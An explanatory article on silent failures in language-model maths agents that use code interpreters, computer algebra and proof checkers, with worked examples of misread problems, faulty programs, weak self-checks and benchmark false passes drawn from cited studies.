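# Silent failures in language-model agents that solve mathematics with code and verification tools

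## How a tool-chained maths agent works and where it can fail unseen

A tool-chained agent is a language model that solves a problem in successive steps and uses outside software for some of them. In mathematics, the software is usually a code interpreter, a sandbox where the model runs programs it writes, mostly in Python. These programs often call a computer algebra system, such as SymPy or SageMath, which manipulates expressions exactly, so that √2 stays √2 instead of becoming 1.414. Some agents also use a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The model reads the problem because it handles ordinary text well and an interpreter cannot read it, but long calculations are left to the interpreter because it does them reliably and the model makes mistakes.

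As of December 2026, the strongest of these systems work at research level, and AI has settled problems that had been open for decades, including Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Already in July, *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 with access to SageMath scored 75.2% on 133 problems drawn from the research literature.

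A tool-chained maths agent can go wrong when it interprets the problem, writes the code, runs it, uses the result, or verifies the answer. In a loud failure, the interpreter raises an exception, the program exceeds its time limit, or the proof checker rejects the proof. A silent failure produces no exception, warning or rejection, so its output looks just like that of a correct run.

### A book bag, link by link

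A school word problem can show the whole chain. Uriah has to take 15 pounds out of his book bag. His comic books weigh a quarter of a pound each and his toys half a pound each. If he takes out 30 comic books, how many toys must he take out? The comic books weigh 7.5 pounds, which leaves 7.5 pounds, or 15 toys.

In *MATHSENSEI*, Das, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) gave this problem to gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model. The model answered 15 when it worked in prose and 0 when it worked with Python.

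The model made its first error at the understanding step, where it has to turn a story into mathematics. If x is the number of toys, the correct equation is 30/4 + x/2 = 15. The model's program used (30 − x)/4 + x/2 = 15, which would be correct if Uriah removed 30 comics and toys in total. A faithful program has the same meaning as the problem it came from, and this one did not. (This can also happen with proof checkers, because autoformalization, the automatic translation of mathematical text into a checker's language, can change the meaning.) The program's last line was also wrong, because it computed 30 − x, which is the number of comics in the program's equation, and labelled it as the number of toys.

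In execution, SymPy correctly solved the equation it received, finding x = 30, and the program printed 0. At the next link, the model read this output and wrote in its solution that, according to the Python code, Uriah needs to remove 0 toys. The model used the result as intended and so passed the mistake on. This link can also introduce an error when the tool's result is correct. In another example from Das and colleagues, the task was to write −2x² − 20x − 53 in the form a(x + d)² + e and add up a, d and e. The online engine Wolfram Alpha correctly returned −2(x + 5)² − 3, but the model took d to be −5 instead of 5 and answered −10 instead of 0.

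This version of the pipeline had no verification link. Suppose someone adds one that substitutes x = 30 back into the program's equation. The left side comes to 0 + 15, so the equation holds and the check accepts a wrong answer, which is called a false pass. Checking the answer against the story would expose the mistake, since 30 comics and no toys weigh 7.5 pounds. The substitution misses the mistake because it uses the equation from the solution it is meant to test. A mistake that appears in both the solution and its check, so that the two agree, is called a shared error.

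Two methods can make the same error without sharing code. Das and colleagues also asked gpt-3.5-turbo how many ways the letters of NINE can be arranged. In prose, the model treated the four letters as distinct and computed 4! = 24. In Python, it took the factorial of the word's length and got 24 again. The right number is 12, because the N occurs twice, so checking the first method against the second would not have caught the error. A check can also fail in the opposite way, by rejecting a right answer (a false rejection), for instance because it expects 1/2 and receives 0.5.

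### Where the design comes from

The basic idea dates from late 2022, when Gao, Madaan and colleagues published *PAL*. They had Codex, an OpenAI model for code, write each solution as a Python program and let the interpreter do the arithmetic. To test this, they took a standard set of school maths problems and replaced one number in each with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1% when it reasoned in prose, but only from 72.0% to 61.2% when it wrote programs. In 16 of 25 cases they inspected, the prose reasoning was nearly the same for the easy and hard versions, so the errors were mostly in the arithmetic, which Python did correctly. But Gao and colleagues claim that computations will be accurate only "given the correctly generated program".

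Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) proposed the same split at the same time in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, and their error analysis shows how often the condition fails. They examined 198 failures on questions about financial tables and reports. In 47% the program used the wrong values, in 33% it had the right values but the wrong logic, and in 15% both were wrong. They judged the answer to be right in the remaining 5%, which makes those cases false rejections by the grader. A program that reads the wrong row of a table can still run without an error. Chen and colleagues also found that a program's output sometimes needs more reasoning before it answers the question, so for such problems they sent it back to the model. In one problem, two trains meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m., and the model has to convert this to 1:03 p.m. If it read the decimal as two hours and five minutes, it would give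 the wrong time even though the computation was correct.

In *ToRA*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained models based on Llama 2 and its coding variant to write some reasoning and then a program, receive its output, and reason again, running at most three programs before answering. The models also receive error messages, so they can try to repair their code. In a hand count of 100 failures on the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, 38% were due to wrong reasoning, 21% to misread diagrams, and 9% each to syntax errors and runtime errors. The shares of syntax and runtime errors are low partly because the count includes only those that remained after repeated repair, whereas a wrong equation triggers no repair.

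MATHSENSEI, the source of the book bag example, chained more tools: web search or recalled knowledge, Python, and Wolfram Alpha, adding each output to the text given to the next step. A final call to the model then wrote the solution. Das and colleagues sorted 106 failures of the version with Python alone, again on MATH. In 51 the code failed to run, in 48 it ran but its reasoning was wrong, and in 7 its output was correct but the final step turned it into a wrong answer. When the code crashed in this version, the pipeline left out its output and the final step still wrote a solution, so a person reading the answer might not know about the crash.

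The balance was different on easier problems. Das and colleagues took 20 school problems that the model solved in prose but got wrong with Python. In 18 of them, the program ran but its logic was wrong, often because it applied complex symbolic methods to a simple calculation. On a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the final step turned a correct program output into a wrong answer in 13 of 20 cases. All these cases were chosen because the model had been right without the tool, so the counts show how the tool causes errors but not how often.

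Later designs build the verification into the program. In *SymCode*, Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal (2025) instruct the model to check its solution inside the script with assertions, which are statements that halt the program if a condition does not hold. If an assertion fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. The assertions helped a little on 60 problems from a hard American school competition, where GPT-5-nano scored 61.7% with them and 58.5% without them, a difference of about two problems. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues point out that a run without failures guarantees nothing if the assertions are weak.

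A script can pass its own checks without testing the steps that determine its answer, as a sample script by GPT-5-nano shows. The task gives a triangle with sides 4, 6 and 8, with squares built outward on two of the sides, and asks for the distance between a corner of one square and a corner of the other. The script solves two equations for the triangle's third vertex, places the squares, and prints the correct distance, 2√10. Its two assertions check that the vertex satisfies the equations the script has just solved, but nothing checks where the squares are. If the script had put the second square on the wrong side of its edge, it would have printed 8, and both assertions would still have passed.

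Later agents can also decide whether to use code at all, a choice that early systems did not leave to the model. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, found that GPT-4o with a code interpreter multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones with code, and was right in both cases. For numbers in between, it often relied on text and was sometimes wrong. The older GPT-3.5 turned to code sooner and got every product right. Using code does not always help, however. In a game where the player must combine given numbers to make 24, some of the programs only calculated and checked values as prose reasoning would, which did little to find the solution. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but a poor choice between text and code still raises no error.

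### A complete agent from 2026

*Bengali Hallucination Detection with Retrieval and Programs* (Hasan and Chowdhury, 2026) describes a system that has nearly all of these parts. Hasan and Chowdhury examined its code and execution logs to see what the parts did. Given a question in Bengali and a proposed answer, the system decides whether the answer is hallucinated, meaning wrong or unsupported. In the run they analysed, it sent 253 of 2,516 items to a maths agent built on Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model.

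The maths agent first looks for a stored answer. A search returns up to three records that seem to match, and the model judges whether any of them contains the same problem with the same numbers. If one does, the agent compares the proposed answer with the stored one and stops. It stopped here on 88 of the 253 items, about a third, without solving the problem. The original code labelled these search hits "exact", although their score does not establish that the wording or the meaning is identical. If the stored answer is wrong, the verdict is wrong too, and the log records an ordinary match.

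In triage, the model sent 2 of the remaining items back as not really mathematical, handled 6 by direct reasoning in text, and sent 157 to the program route. On that route, it writes a strategy and then a Python program, runs the program with a 20-second limit, and may repair and rerun it, for up to five runs in total. The logs contain 204 program runs, of which 49, spread over 35 items, produced error output. These failures are loud, and the error message can prompt a repair.

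The same model then inspects the code and its output and compares the result with the proposed answer. Of the 157 items on the program route, 155 reached this inspection. Hasan and Chowdhury state that neither a normal program exit nor the "exact_answer" field, which the inspecting model fills in, proves the mathematics correct. A program can finish normally after solving the wrong equation, as the book bag program did. A model that has misread a question may well misread it again when checking its own program, which is how a shared error arises.

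For the other two items, the model gave its verdict in text after two attempts at execution produced no working program. They are logged in the same category as the 155, so anyone who counts by category will find 157 answers apparently settled by code.

The last way a failure can go unseen is through a default label. The system labels an answer "hallucinated" only if the agent gives a clear "no". Any other output, including a garbled or missing verdict, defaults to "not hallucinated". On one item, which asked for the real solutions of an inequality, SymPy stopped with a type error and the agent never reached a verdict, but the results file lists the proposed answer as sound.

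The number of verdicts that went wrong through these exits is unknown because the competition that supplied the test items has not released the correct labels. The system's overall score of 0.956 out of 1 covers all kinds of questions, a tenth of which were mathematics. The counts therefore show only how often the agent took a route where an error could go unnoticed.

### Wrong with reasons, right without them

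Because the labels are missing, it is also unclear whether the proposed answer to the inequality was right. The system had no grounds for approving it, even if the verdict was correct.

In the book bag example, a wrong answer looks justified because the equation, program, printed result and closing sentence are all consistent with one another, but they describe a different bag from the one in the problem. A right answer with no justification looks more harmless. In an example from Das and colleagues, the model passed an equation between two fractions to Wolfram Alpha, got back x = −2, and reported it. The answer is correct, but the solution contains no steps that a reader could follow or test. The triangle script is a subtler variant, since its distance is right but its assertions don't check the part most likely to go wrong.

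Most benchmarks compare final answers, so they count the first kind of failure as an error and give the second full marks. A user with a new problem has no answer key and must rely on the agent's own account of what it checked and how confident it is. The stated confidence is useful only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

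## Misread problems: errors between the text, the mathematical model and the solver

In the book bag problem, the language model went straight from the story to a program, so it is hard to tell whether it misunderstood the story or understood it and wrote the wrong equation. These steps are separate in optimisation modelling, which turns a practical decision, such as how much of each product to make, into a quantity to maximise or minimise and a set of constraints. An agent typically writes down this mathematical model and then writes code for a solver, software that finds the best plan the constraints allow. Researchers can compare the problem text, the mathematical model, the code and the solver's output to find where an error came in.

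### One inequality the wrong way round

Suppose a workshop earns 3 on each unit of product A and 4 on each unit of product B. It can make at most 30 units in total, and it has promised a customer at least twice as many A as B. The written model maximises 3A + 4B subject to A + B ≤ 30, A ≥ 2B and A, B ≥ 0. B earns more per unit, so the best plan is to make as many B as the promise allows, which gives 20 A and 10 B for a profit of 100.

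"Twice as many A as B" is easy to write backwards. If the code contains B ≥ 2A instead of A ≥ 2B, the solver returns 0 A and 30 B and reports an optimum of 120, which is correct for the problem it received. As in the book bag problem, substituting the result into the coded constraints reveals no error. But the customer gets no A, and no plan that keeps the promise can earn 120.

Other slips with the same sentence give other results:

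| Ratio constraint in the code | Plan returned | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|
| A ≥ 2B (faithful) | 20 A, 10 B | 100 |
| B ≥ 2A (reversed) | 0 A, 30 B | 120 |
| 2A ≥ B (the 2 on the wrong side) | 10 A, 20 B | 110 |
| none (promise forgotten) | 0 A, 30 B | 120 |

Reversing the promise and forgetting it produce the same output, so a reader can't tell from the output which mistake the agent made, and may not even be able to tell that it made one. If A earned 4 and B earned 3, the best plan would be 30 A and no B, and the code would return that plan even with the 2 on the wrong side or the promise missing.

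Whether a check can find the error depends on where it arose. If the written model has A ≥ 2B and only the code reverses it, comparing the model with the code exposes the mistake. If the written model already has B ≥ 2A and the code copies it correctly, the two agree, and the error can be found only by going back to the problem text.

### Where the errors arise

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 seem to disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the code.

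*SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes syntactic errors, where the code crashes or the solver finds that no plan meets the constraints, from semantic errors, where the code returns a value without an error message but for a different problem from the one in the text. On IndustryOR, a benchmark of optimisation problems, semantic errors were more common and much harder to repair. When the language model reviewed its own work for up to three rounds, it corrected 66.7% of the syntactic errors but only 21.4% of the semantic ones.

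SemOPT, a system built in response, adds a small second model that scores how well a program fits the problem text. This model was trained on pairs of programs that both run, only one of which gives the right optimum. Many of the bad examples were good programs damaged on purpose, for instance by flipping an inequality or deleting a constraint. If a program scores too low, the system starts again and chooses a general strategy, then a written model, then code, so that it can return to the step where the error began. With GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, as the generator, accuracy on IndustryOR rose from 47.6% to 64.3%.

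The score does depend on the problem text. One program scored 0.72 out of 1 on a problem that required whole quantities of food. When Zhou and colleagues changed the text to allow fractions but kept the same program, the score fell to 0.41. The margins can be small, though. In a planning problem where unmet demand could carry over to the next period, the program that allowed for this scored 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the one that missed it.

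After this correction, 40 problems on the three hardest benchmarks still had wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues traced 28 of them to the written model, 9 to the strategy and only 3 to the solver code. Fifteen of the 28 were errors in the constraints, which they attribute to requirements that the text implies but doesn't state.

The code does worse in the second study, *ORSMT* by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026). They gave 3,034 problems to six sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from 2024, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each of the 18,204 outputs was supposed to contain a written model and a program. To compare the two, they used an SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. It looks for a plan that the written model allows and the code forbids, and then for the opposite. In the workshop example, 20 A and 10 B would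 be such a plan if the code reversed the promise and the written model did not. If no such plan exists in either direction, and the written model and the code rank the plans in the same order, they describe the same problem.

This procedure proved 7,867 pairs equivalent and 1,905 different. Most of the other outputs lacked a usable model or program, often because the program had crashed. For 951 pairs, the solver settled every comparison between individual constraints. In 546 of these, the code added a restriction that the written model did not imply, and in 415 it dropped one that the written model contained. Some pairs had both faults, and 256 had neither.

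The code was at fault in 3 cases out of 40 in one study and in hundreds out of 951 in the other. Much of the gap comes from how the samples were produced. Zhang and colleagues report 7,620 checks in this part of the work, covering each original output and three attempted repairs. That is four checks for each of the 1,905 pairs already proved to differ, so the 951 pairs appear to come entirely from that group. Every pair in such a sample has a mismatch, so the counts show what kinds of mismatch occur, not how often code departs from the model. If an agent misreads the text but codes its misreading correctly, the result is among the 7,867 equivalent pairs, outside the sample. SemOPT's sample is biased toward fewer code errors, because the system had already repaired crashes and had written its code from a finished model before anyone counted the errors.

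A mismatch between the written model and the code also does not show which one is wrong. In one problem about tour packages, the code correctly included a capacity limit that the problem text states but the written model had left out.

The size of the generator also matters, which may help reconcile the ORSMT results with SemOPT's. The smallest model had a discrepancy between written model and code in 33.2% of its outputs, or about 1,000. About 680 more had code that matched the written model but a wrong or missing answer. For the largest model, about 100 outputs had a discrepancy, and about 600 had matching code but a wrong or missing answer. Some of those 600 may have failed only in reporting the result, but most of them probably solved the wrong problem correctly. This suggests that weak language models often make errors in coding their written model, while stronger ones make most of their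 errors in translating the problem into a written model, which fits SemOPT's 28 against 3.

This explains most of the disagreement but doesn't establish the true proportions. Measuring them would require tracing every wrong answer from one generator, before any repair, to the step where the error began. Neither team did this, and neither used one of the strongest models of 2026.

### Right optimum, wrong model

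Benchmarks in this field usually check only the optimal value, so a wrong model passes if that value is correct. Zhang and colleagues made single changes to reference models and kept the 10,781 that provably altered the problem. Comparing optimal values missed 4,721 of these changes (44%), including 53.5% of deleted constraints but only 13.2% of reversed inequalities. Deleting a constraint often leaves the optimal value unchanged because the best solution would satisfy the constraint anyway.

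Agents' own errors seem to go undetected less often than those in the editing experiment. On 100 problems with reference formulations, SemOPT's optimum matched the reference in 49 cases, and after checking the disputed ones by hand, Zhou and colleagues accepted 47. In one false pass, the text called for a total investment of 200,000 yuan, but the formulation required "at most" 200,000. The answer was still right because the best plan used the whole budget. The rate of undetected errors may be lower because real misreadings tend to change more than one line, but a test on 100 problems can't establish that.

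In a problem from the IndustryOR benchmark, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to plan the production of toy boats, planes, trains and trucks. Its mathematical model required at least as many planes as boats, but its code required at least as many boats as planes, so at least one was wrong. Under either constraint, the best plan is to make 89 trains and nothing else, for a profit of 623, which matches the benchmark's answer. ReLoop, a checker that runs the program and tests its behaviour, returned "Verified" with full confidence. The mistake would matter if someone reused the program with prices that made planes worth producing.

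ReLoop's execution check flagged only 181 of 1,897 pairs that provably differed. Opt-Verifier, which has a language model judge the structure of the formulation, flagged 87% of the differing pairs but also 58% of the equivalent ones. Neither tool was built for exactly this comparison. In one case, Opt-Verifier rejected a correct assignment of building firms to stores at a cost of 34 and proposed another that it also priced at 34, although the costs it listed for that alternative add up to 37.

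Even a perfect comparison of the written model with the code can give a false pass when both contain the same error, as happened in the tour-package problem. The task is to find the cheapest mix of four packages that meets two capacity limits and two minimum levels of quality. The smallest Qwen model left the quality requirements out of both the written model and the code, so the cheapest plan was to book nothing, at a cost of zero. Adding a capacity limit that was missing from the written model made it equivalent to the code, but the answer was still zero. The solver found the right cost, 16,300, only after Zhang and colleagues restored the quality requirements from the text.

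The obvious remedy is to have a language model read the problem again. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 1,452 candidate solutions, giving the reviewer the problem text, the mathematical model and that model's best plan. When asked for a single overall judgment, the reviewer flagged 11 of the 576 candidates with wrong answers. When it had to quote the sentence behind each constraint and list every requirement that had no constraint, it flagged 410 of the 576, but also 373 of the 876 candidates with right answers. A user who acted on every flag from the second version would therefore rework more than two fifths of the correct solutions.

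A judge trained for the purpose may help. Zhou and colleagues measured how often different judges score a faithful program above an unfaithful one that also runs, where guessing would give 50%. Across three benchmarks, on programs from the same generator, GPT-4.1 Nano ranked the pair correctly 60% to 70% of the time, and the trained judge 74% to 83%.

### Problems that have no answer

Unlike the problems discussed so far, some have no correct reading because their conditions contradict each other or leave out something essential. The agent should then point out the contradiction or the missing information.

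In early tests, language models often failed to notice that a problem was unsolvable. For *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers*, Rahman, Ye and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 turn valid competition problems into unsolvable ones, and human reviewers confirmed 363 of them. The team gave these to ten language models without warning them that the problems might be faulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, noticing the fault in a third of the problems. Llama 3 70B noticed it in 7%, although it did about as well as GPT-4 on valid problems. The set was deliberately hard, since the team kept only problems whose fault GPT-4 had missed at first.

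In one of them, eight pounds of feathers and two ounces of gold cost $932, and fourteen pounds of feathers and three ounces of gold also cost $932. The question is what five pounds of feathers and five ounces of gold would cost. More of both goods cannot cost the same, but GPT-4 Turbo answered $5,825, Gemini $1,160 and Qwen 1.5 $3,883.33. GPT-4 Turbo's figure is the exact solution of the two equations, which give gold a price of $1,398 an ounce and feathers a price of minus $233 a pound. A computer algebra system would return these numbers without an error, because the equations don't require prices to be positive. Adding such a tool would therefore make the arithmetic more reliable, but the answer would still be nonsensical.

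A correct hint that the problem was faulty raised Gemini's rate from 33% to 96%. This suggests that the models could often find the fault but didn't look for it. However, every problem in the set was faulty, so a model that simply believed the hint would also have scored well, which weakens this evidence.

Newer models still answer many such questions. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models did well on solvable questions but declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of those with essential information missing. Its test differs from the 2024 one, so comparing their percentages doesn't measure progress. The paper also finds that a model may give a definite answer even after its reasoning has identified that information is missing. These failures occur after the model has interpreted the problem correctly.

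At research level, *Soohak* (2026) tests for the same weakness with questions its organisers had rejected from their own benchmark for logical flaws or missing assumptions. A response gets credit only if it states that the question has no well-defined answer as written. A refusal that does not engage with the mathematics counts as wrong, so a model cannot pass by refusing every question.

### Valid proofs of unintended statements

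An ambiguous problem falls between a sound one and a broken one, because its wording allows a reading that its author did not intend. Open research questions are often ambiguous because mathematicians write them for colleagues who know the conventions.

The clearest figures on misread problems come from a Google DeepMind study, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025, the team ran an agent called Aletheia, built on Gemini Deep Think, on 700 problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős and listed as open on a website maintained by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Aletheia checks its own arguments in ordinary language, and this check left 212 potentially correct responses. Human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Of the 63, 13 answered the question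 Erdős meant, and the other 50 answered a reading he had not intended.

So almost four in five of the valid arguments answered an unintended reading of the problem, often one that made it trivial. Problems that stay open for decades are hard under their intended reading, so an agent that tries 700 of them will succeed disproportionately often where a loose reading makes one easy. The share is specific to this set, and textbook exercises wouldn't produce anything like it. But the same selection effect occurs wherever people run an agent on a list of unsolved problems and look only at the successes.

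Most of the 50 cases arose from a term with more than one accepted meaning. "Convolution", for example, can refer to two different ways of combining sequences. Bloom's site states which conventions it uses, but Feng and colleagues had not given these to Aletheia. A better prompt could probably fix that part of the problem.

In other cases no prompt could have helped, because the problem text itself was wrong. Problem 75 asks whether there is an infinite graph that needs uncountably many colours if linked points must differ in colour, while each of its finite parts contains a large set of points with no links between them. Aletheia gave a correct, non-trivial solution to the question as listed, using a theorem from 2020. Outside experts then pointed out that the intended question also restricts the size of the graph. The website had accurately copied the wording from a 1995 paper by Erdős,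 which contained the mistake. Erdős had stated the problem correctly elsewhere.

Checking the proof could not have revealed the flaw in the statement. A formal proof checker would also have accepted a correct proof of that statement, as Aletheia's own verifier did. Feng and colleagues report that the longest step was determining whether solutions addressed the intended problem and whether they were already in the literature.

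Another approach is to settle the interpretation of a problem before the agent starts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) states 68 open conjectures in the language of the Lean proof checker, and an agent must prove or disprove exactly that statement. Where the original wording allowed several interpretations, Bloom chose the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. This prevents the agent from substituting an easier question, but a mistake in translating a conjecture into Lean would mislead every agent. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other four models solved none.

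Adamczewski and Bloom also reviewed an earlier project in which an agent had settled nine Lean statements of Erdős problems. The statements came from seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. In Problem 741, the ambiguity was in the word "density", which describes how large a share of the whole numbers a set contains in the long run. Density has several definitions because that share may keep fluctuating instead of settling on one value. The agent disproved the conjecture for exact density, which requires the share to settle, and proved it for upper density, the highest level the share keeps returning to. The question is still open for lower density, the lowest such level.

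## SageMath agents on research problems: code errors that show and code errors that do not

An agent can understand a problem and still write code that computes something else. Snopov and Magai's July 2026 SageMath study counted visible failures in unusual detail, and its results also show how much such a count can miss.

### Fifteen models, with and without SageMath

Snopov and Magai selected 133 problems from RealMath, a benchmark that takes its questions from theorems in recent mathematics papers. They chose problems for which experiments in SageMath looked useful and whose answers a computer can compare. The answer is a number in 60 problems and a symbolic expression in 73. Fourteen language models and Fugu-Ultra, a system that coordinates several models, each tried every problem once by reasoning alone and once as an agent.

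The agent can make up to 15 calls to SageMath before it answers. Each call runs a short program for at most 45 seconds and returns its output or error message. The agent can also look up SageMath's documentation, but most models rarely did.

Every model scored higher as an agent with SageMath than without tools, by 9.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 had the best result, rising from 67.7% to 75.2%. Qwen 3.7-Max gained the most, from 42.1% to 69.9%, and Kimi K2.7 gained the least, 1.5 points, or two problems. SageMath may not account for all of the gain, because the agents also had different instructions and wrote far more text. As an agent, Qwen used about 99 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as it did without tools, yet SageMath ran for only 4% of Qwen's solving time.

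On four problems, at least one model succeeded without tools but no agent did. Snopov and Magai conclude that the agent loop destroyed solutions that reasoning alone had produced. They may be right, but each model had only one attempt in each setting, and a lucky guess without tools would give the same result. On each of ten problems, only one of the 30 combinations of model and setting produced the correct answer, so chance could account for some of the four.

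### What 2,547 exceptions leave out

The agents' programs raised 2,547 exceptions:

| Exception | Count | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| TypeError | 786 | The program gives a function the wrong kind of object |
| NameError | 664 | The program uses a variable that does not exist |
| AttributeError | 426 | The program asks an object for a function it lacks |
| SyntaxError | 336 | The text is not valid code |
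| Others | 335 | Various, such as a failed import |

Claude Opus 4.7 caused 31 of these and DeepSeek V3.2 caused 459. Grok 4.3 produced 248 of the 336 syntax errors because it repeatedly wrote loops on a single line in a way Python does not allow. Most of the NameErrors arose because each call starts a new session without the variables from earlier calls. This design makes a common mistake visible. In a session that kept its variables, the same program might have used an outdated value and run normally.

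The table excludes programs that timed out. Claude Sonnet 5's code raised only 62 exceptions, but 41% of the model's calls hit the 45-second limit.

After a failed call, GPT-5.5's next call succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 16% for Sonnet 5, mostly because Sonnet retried variants of a computation that was too large to finish. Success here means only that the program ran, so if an agent removes a TypeError by converting a value in a way that changes its meaning, the next call still counts as a recovery. The agents were instructed not to use a failed call as evidence, but this does not protect against errors in calls that succeeded.

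The share of calls that ran is also a weak indicator of the share of answers that were right. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78% of calls ran, and for DeepSeek V4-Flash, 77%, yet Gemini solved 69.9% of the problems and DeepSeek 42.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 73.7%, more than either, although only 66% of its calls ran. Some of these differences must come from the models' mathematical ability, and Snopov and Magai did not count how many of the programs that ran had computed the wrong thing.

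A study from another field did make that count. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write Python programs to answer 30 questions from the databases of Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Each question ran three times under each of four conditions:

| What the model had | Programs that ran, out of 90 | Wrong among those that ran |
|---|---|---|
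| The question and the name of the dataset | 71 | 46 (64.8%) |
| Also a description of the dataset's codes | 69 | 23 (33.3%) |
| Also up to three attempts, with error messages | 90 | 21 (23.3%) |
| Up to three attempts, without error messages | 87 | 18 (20.7%) |

With error messages, every program eventually ran, but more than a fifth of the results were still wrong. Being able to try again helped, but the last two conditions both produced 69 right answers out of 90, so the error messages added no measurable benefit. The description of the codes prevented many silent errors because it gave the category of people or goods that each code stood for. The percentages may not carry over to mathematics, where choosing the right database column is rarely the difficulty. The result about error messages probably does carry over, because an exception contains information about the code but not about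 whether the code answers the question.

### How a program can run and be wrong

The effect of rounding is easy to reproduce. In Python, the expression `math.sqrt(10**16 + 1).is_integer()` tests whether the square root of 10,000,000,000,000,001 is a whole number, and it returns True. But the number is not a square, since the square of 100,000,000 is one less and the next square is 200 million higher.

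`math.sqrt` uses floating-point numbers, which have 53 binary digits of precision and so cannot represent every whole number above 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. Python therefore rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 to 10¹⁶ before taking the root, which gives exactly 100,000,000. Without this rounding, the result would be the same, because the true root is about 100,000,000.000000005 and the nearest floating-point number is 100,000,000. The test `math.isqrt(n)**2 == n` uses only whole numbers and correctly returns False.

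Testing the program on small numbers would not reveal the fault. Suppose an agent has to find the smallest positive whole number n for which n² + 1 is a square. There is none, because n² + 1 lies between n² and (n + 1)². A program with the floating-point test correctly rejects every n up to 67,108,863 and then reports 67,108,864 as the answer. A simple Python loop reaches that number in well under a minute.

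Other errors are just as quiet:

| Task | Fault in the program | Output | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the divisors of 36 | The loop stops at 35 | 8 | 9 |
| Find positive whole numbers with x² − 61y² = 1 | The search stops at y = 1,000,000 | No solution | The smallest has y = 226,153,980 |
| Find the side of a square with area 9 | The program does not declare the side positive and prints the first solution | −3 | 3 |
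| Count the whole numbers with x² = 9 | The program declares x positive | 1 | 2 |
| Two bells ring every 4 and 6 minutes; find the gap between joint rings | The program computes the greatest common divisor | 2 | 12 |

The mistake with the divisors is common because Python's `range(1, 36)` ends at 35. The two rows about positive numbers involve assumptions about variables in a computer algebra system. By default, SymPy allows a variable to be any complex number, so the program has to declare that a length is positive or that a count is a whole number. The SymCode prompt of Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues requires such declarations for this reason. If the program declares something that the problem does not justify, SymPy discards valid solutions without a message.

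An empty search result is especially hard to interpret. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) describes two months of research in which Claude wrote all the code. When a solver found nothing, the space of candidate formulas might have been too small, or the whole approach might have been wrong. Padhi wasted considerable effort enlarging a search space that could never have contained the answer. The solution was to have the solver report the number of candidates before comparing them with the data. If there were none, the search space was too small. If there were some but all failed, the approach was wrong.

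Padhi also reports a sign error that corrupted two days of output and was discovered because the discrepancy was exactly twice a known term. Another fault was in a computer algebra library, where a routine failed on the library's own documented examples. Padhi found this by running each new tool on a solved problem before using it on an open one.

Odd output sometimes reveals a code error, if the agent notices it. On a differential equation from the SageMath study, GPT-5.5's first numerical routine returned complex numbers where the answer had to be real, and the agent rewrote the calculation. In *PRBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce physics papers, a program ran to completion with zero output, and agents typically accepted such results as valid.

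How often each kind of error occurs in mathematics is unclear. When Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues replaced SymPy with ordinary numerical Python, GPT-5-nano's score on 60 competition problems fell from 58.5% to 48.3%, or by about six problems. Rounding may explain part of the drop, but the model also lost SymPy's equation solver. The researchers attributed 56.2% of the errors made with SymPy to misreading the problem and 31.3% to misusing SymPy's functions. Misuse can cause a crash or a wrong result, and the percentages do not separate the two.

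### Two formulas from a handful of knots

In the SageMath study, one of GPT-5.5's correct answers rests on code that ran properly but could not establish the general result. The problem concerns twisted torus knots, which wind around a doughnut shape and have an extra twist in two neighbouring strands. Two whole numbers, p and k, determine each knot. The task is to find formulas for its two torsion orders, whole numbers derived from an algebraic structure called knot Floer homology.

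SageMath has no command for either torsion order, so the agent described the knots as braids and had SageMath compute their Alexander polynomials, a much older and simpler description of a knot, for small p and k = 1. Its first attempt to list the gaps between the exponents in each polynomial failed with a TypeError, which it fixed. For p = 5, the gaps are 1, 4, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 4 and 1, the largest of which is 4. The largest gap was p − 1 in every case the agent computed, and the agent proposed p − 1 as the formula for the first torsion order.

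For the second, the agent built a matrix from the gaps and had SageMath reduce it to a diagonal form that gives the torsion order. With k = 1, the results for p = 4 to 8 were 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, which match ⌊(p − 2)/2⌋, or half of p − 2 rounded down. The agent repeated the calculations with k = 2 and k = 3 for p = 3 to 6 and found that k made no difference. For larger p, SageMath timed out or crashed. Both formulas the agent submitted are correct.

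If SageMath made no mistake, the computation gives the torsion orders of the individual knots, but only by relying on a theorem that the gaps determine the whole knot Floer structure for knots of this type. The agent supplied this theorem from its own knowledge, and the computation did not check it. The second formula rests on 11 knots, and the calculations do not rule out a different value at p = 9 or k = 4. Snopov and Magai call the trace "finite-instance evidence rather than a proof".

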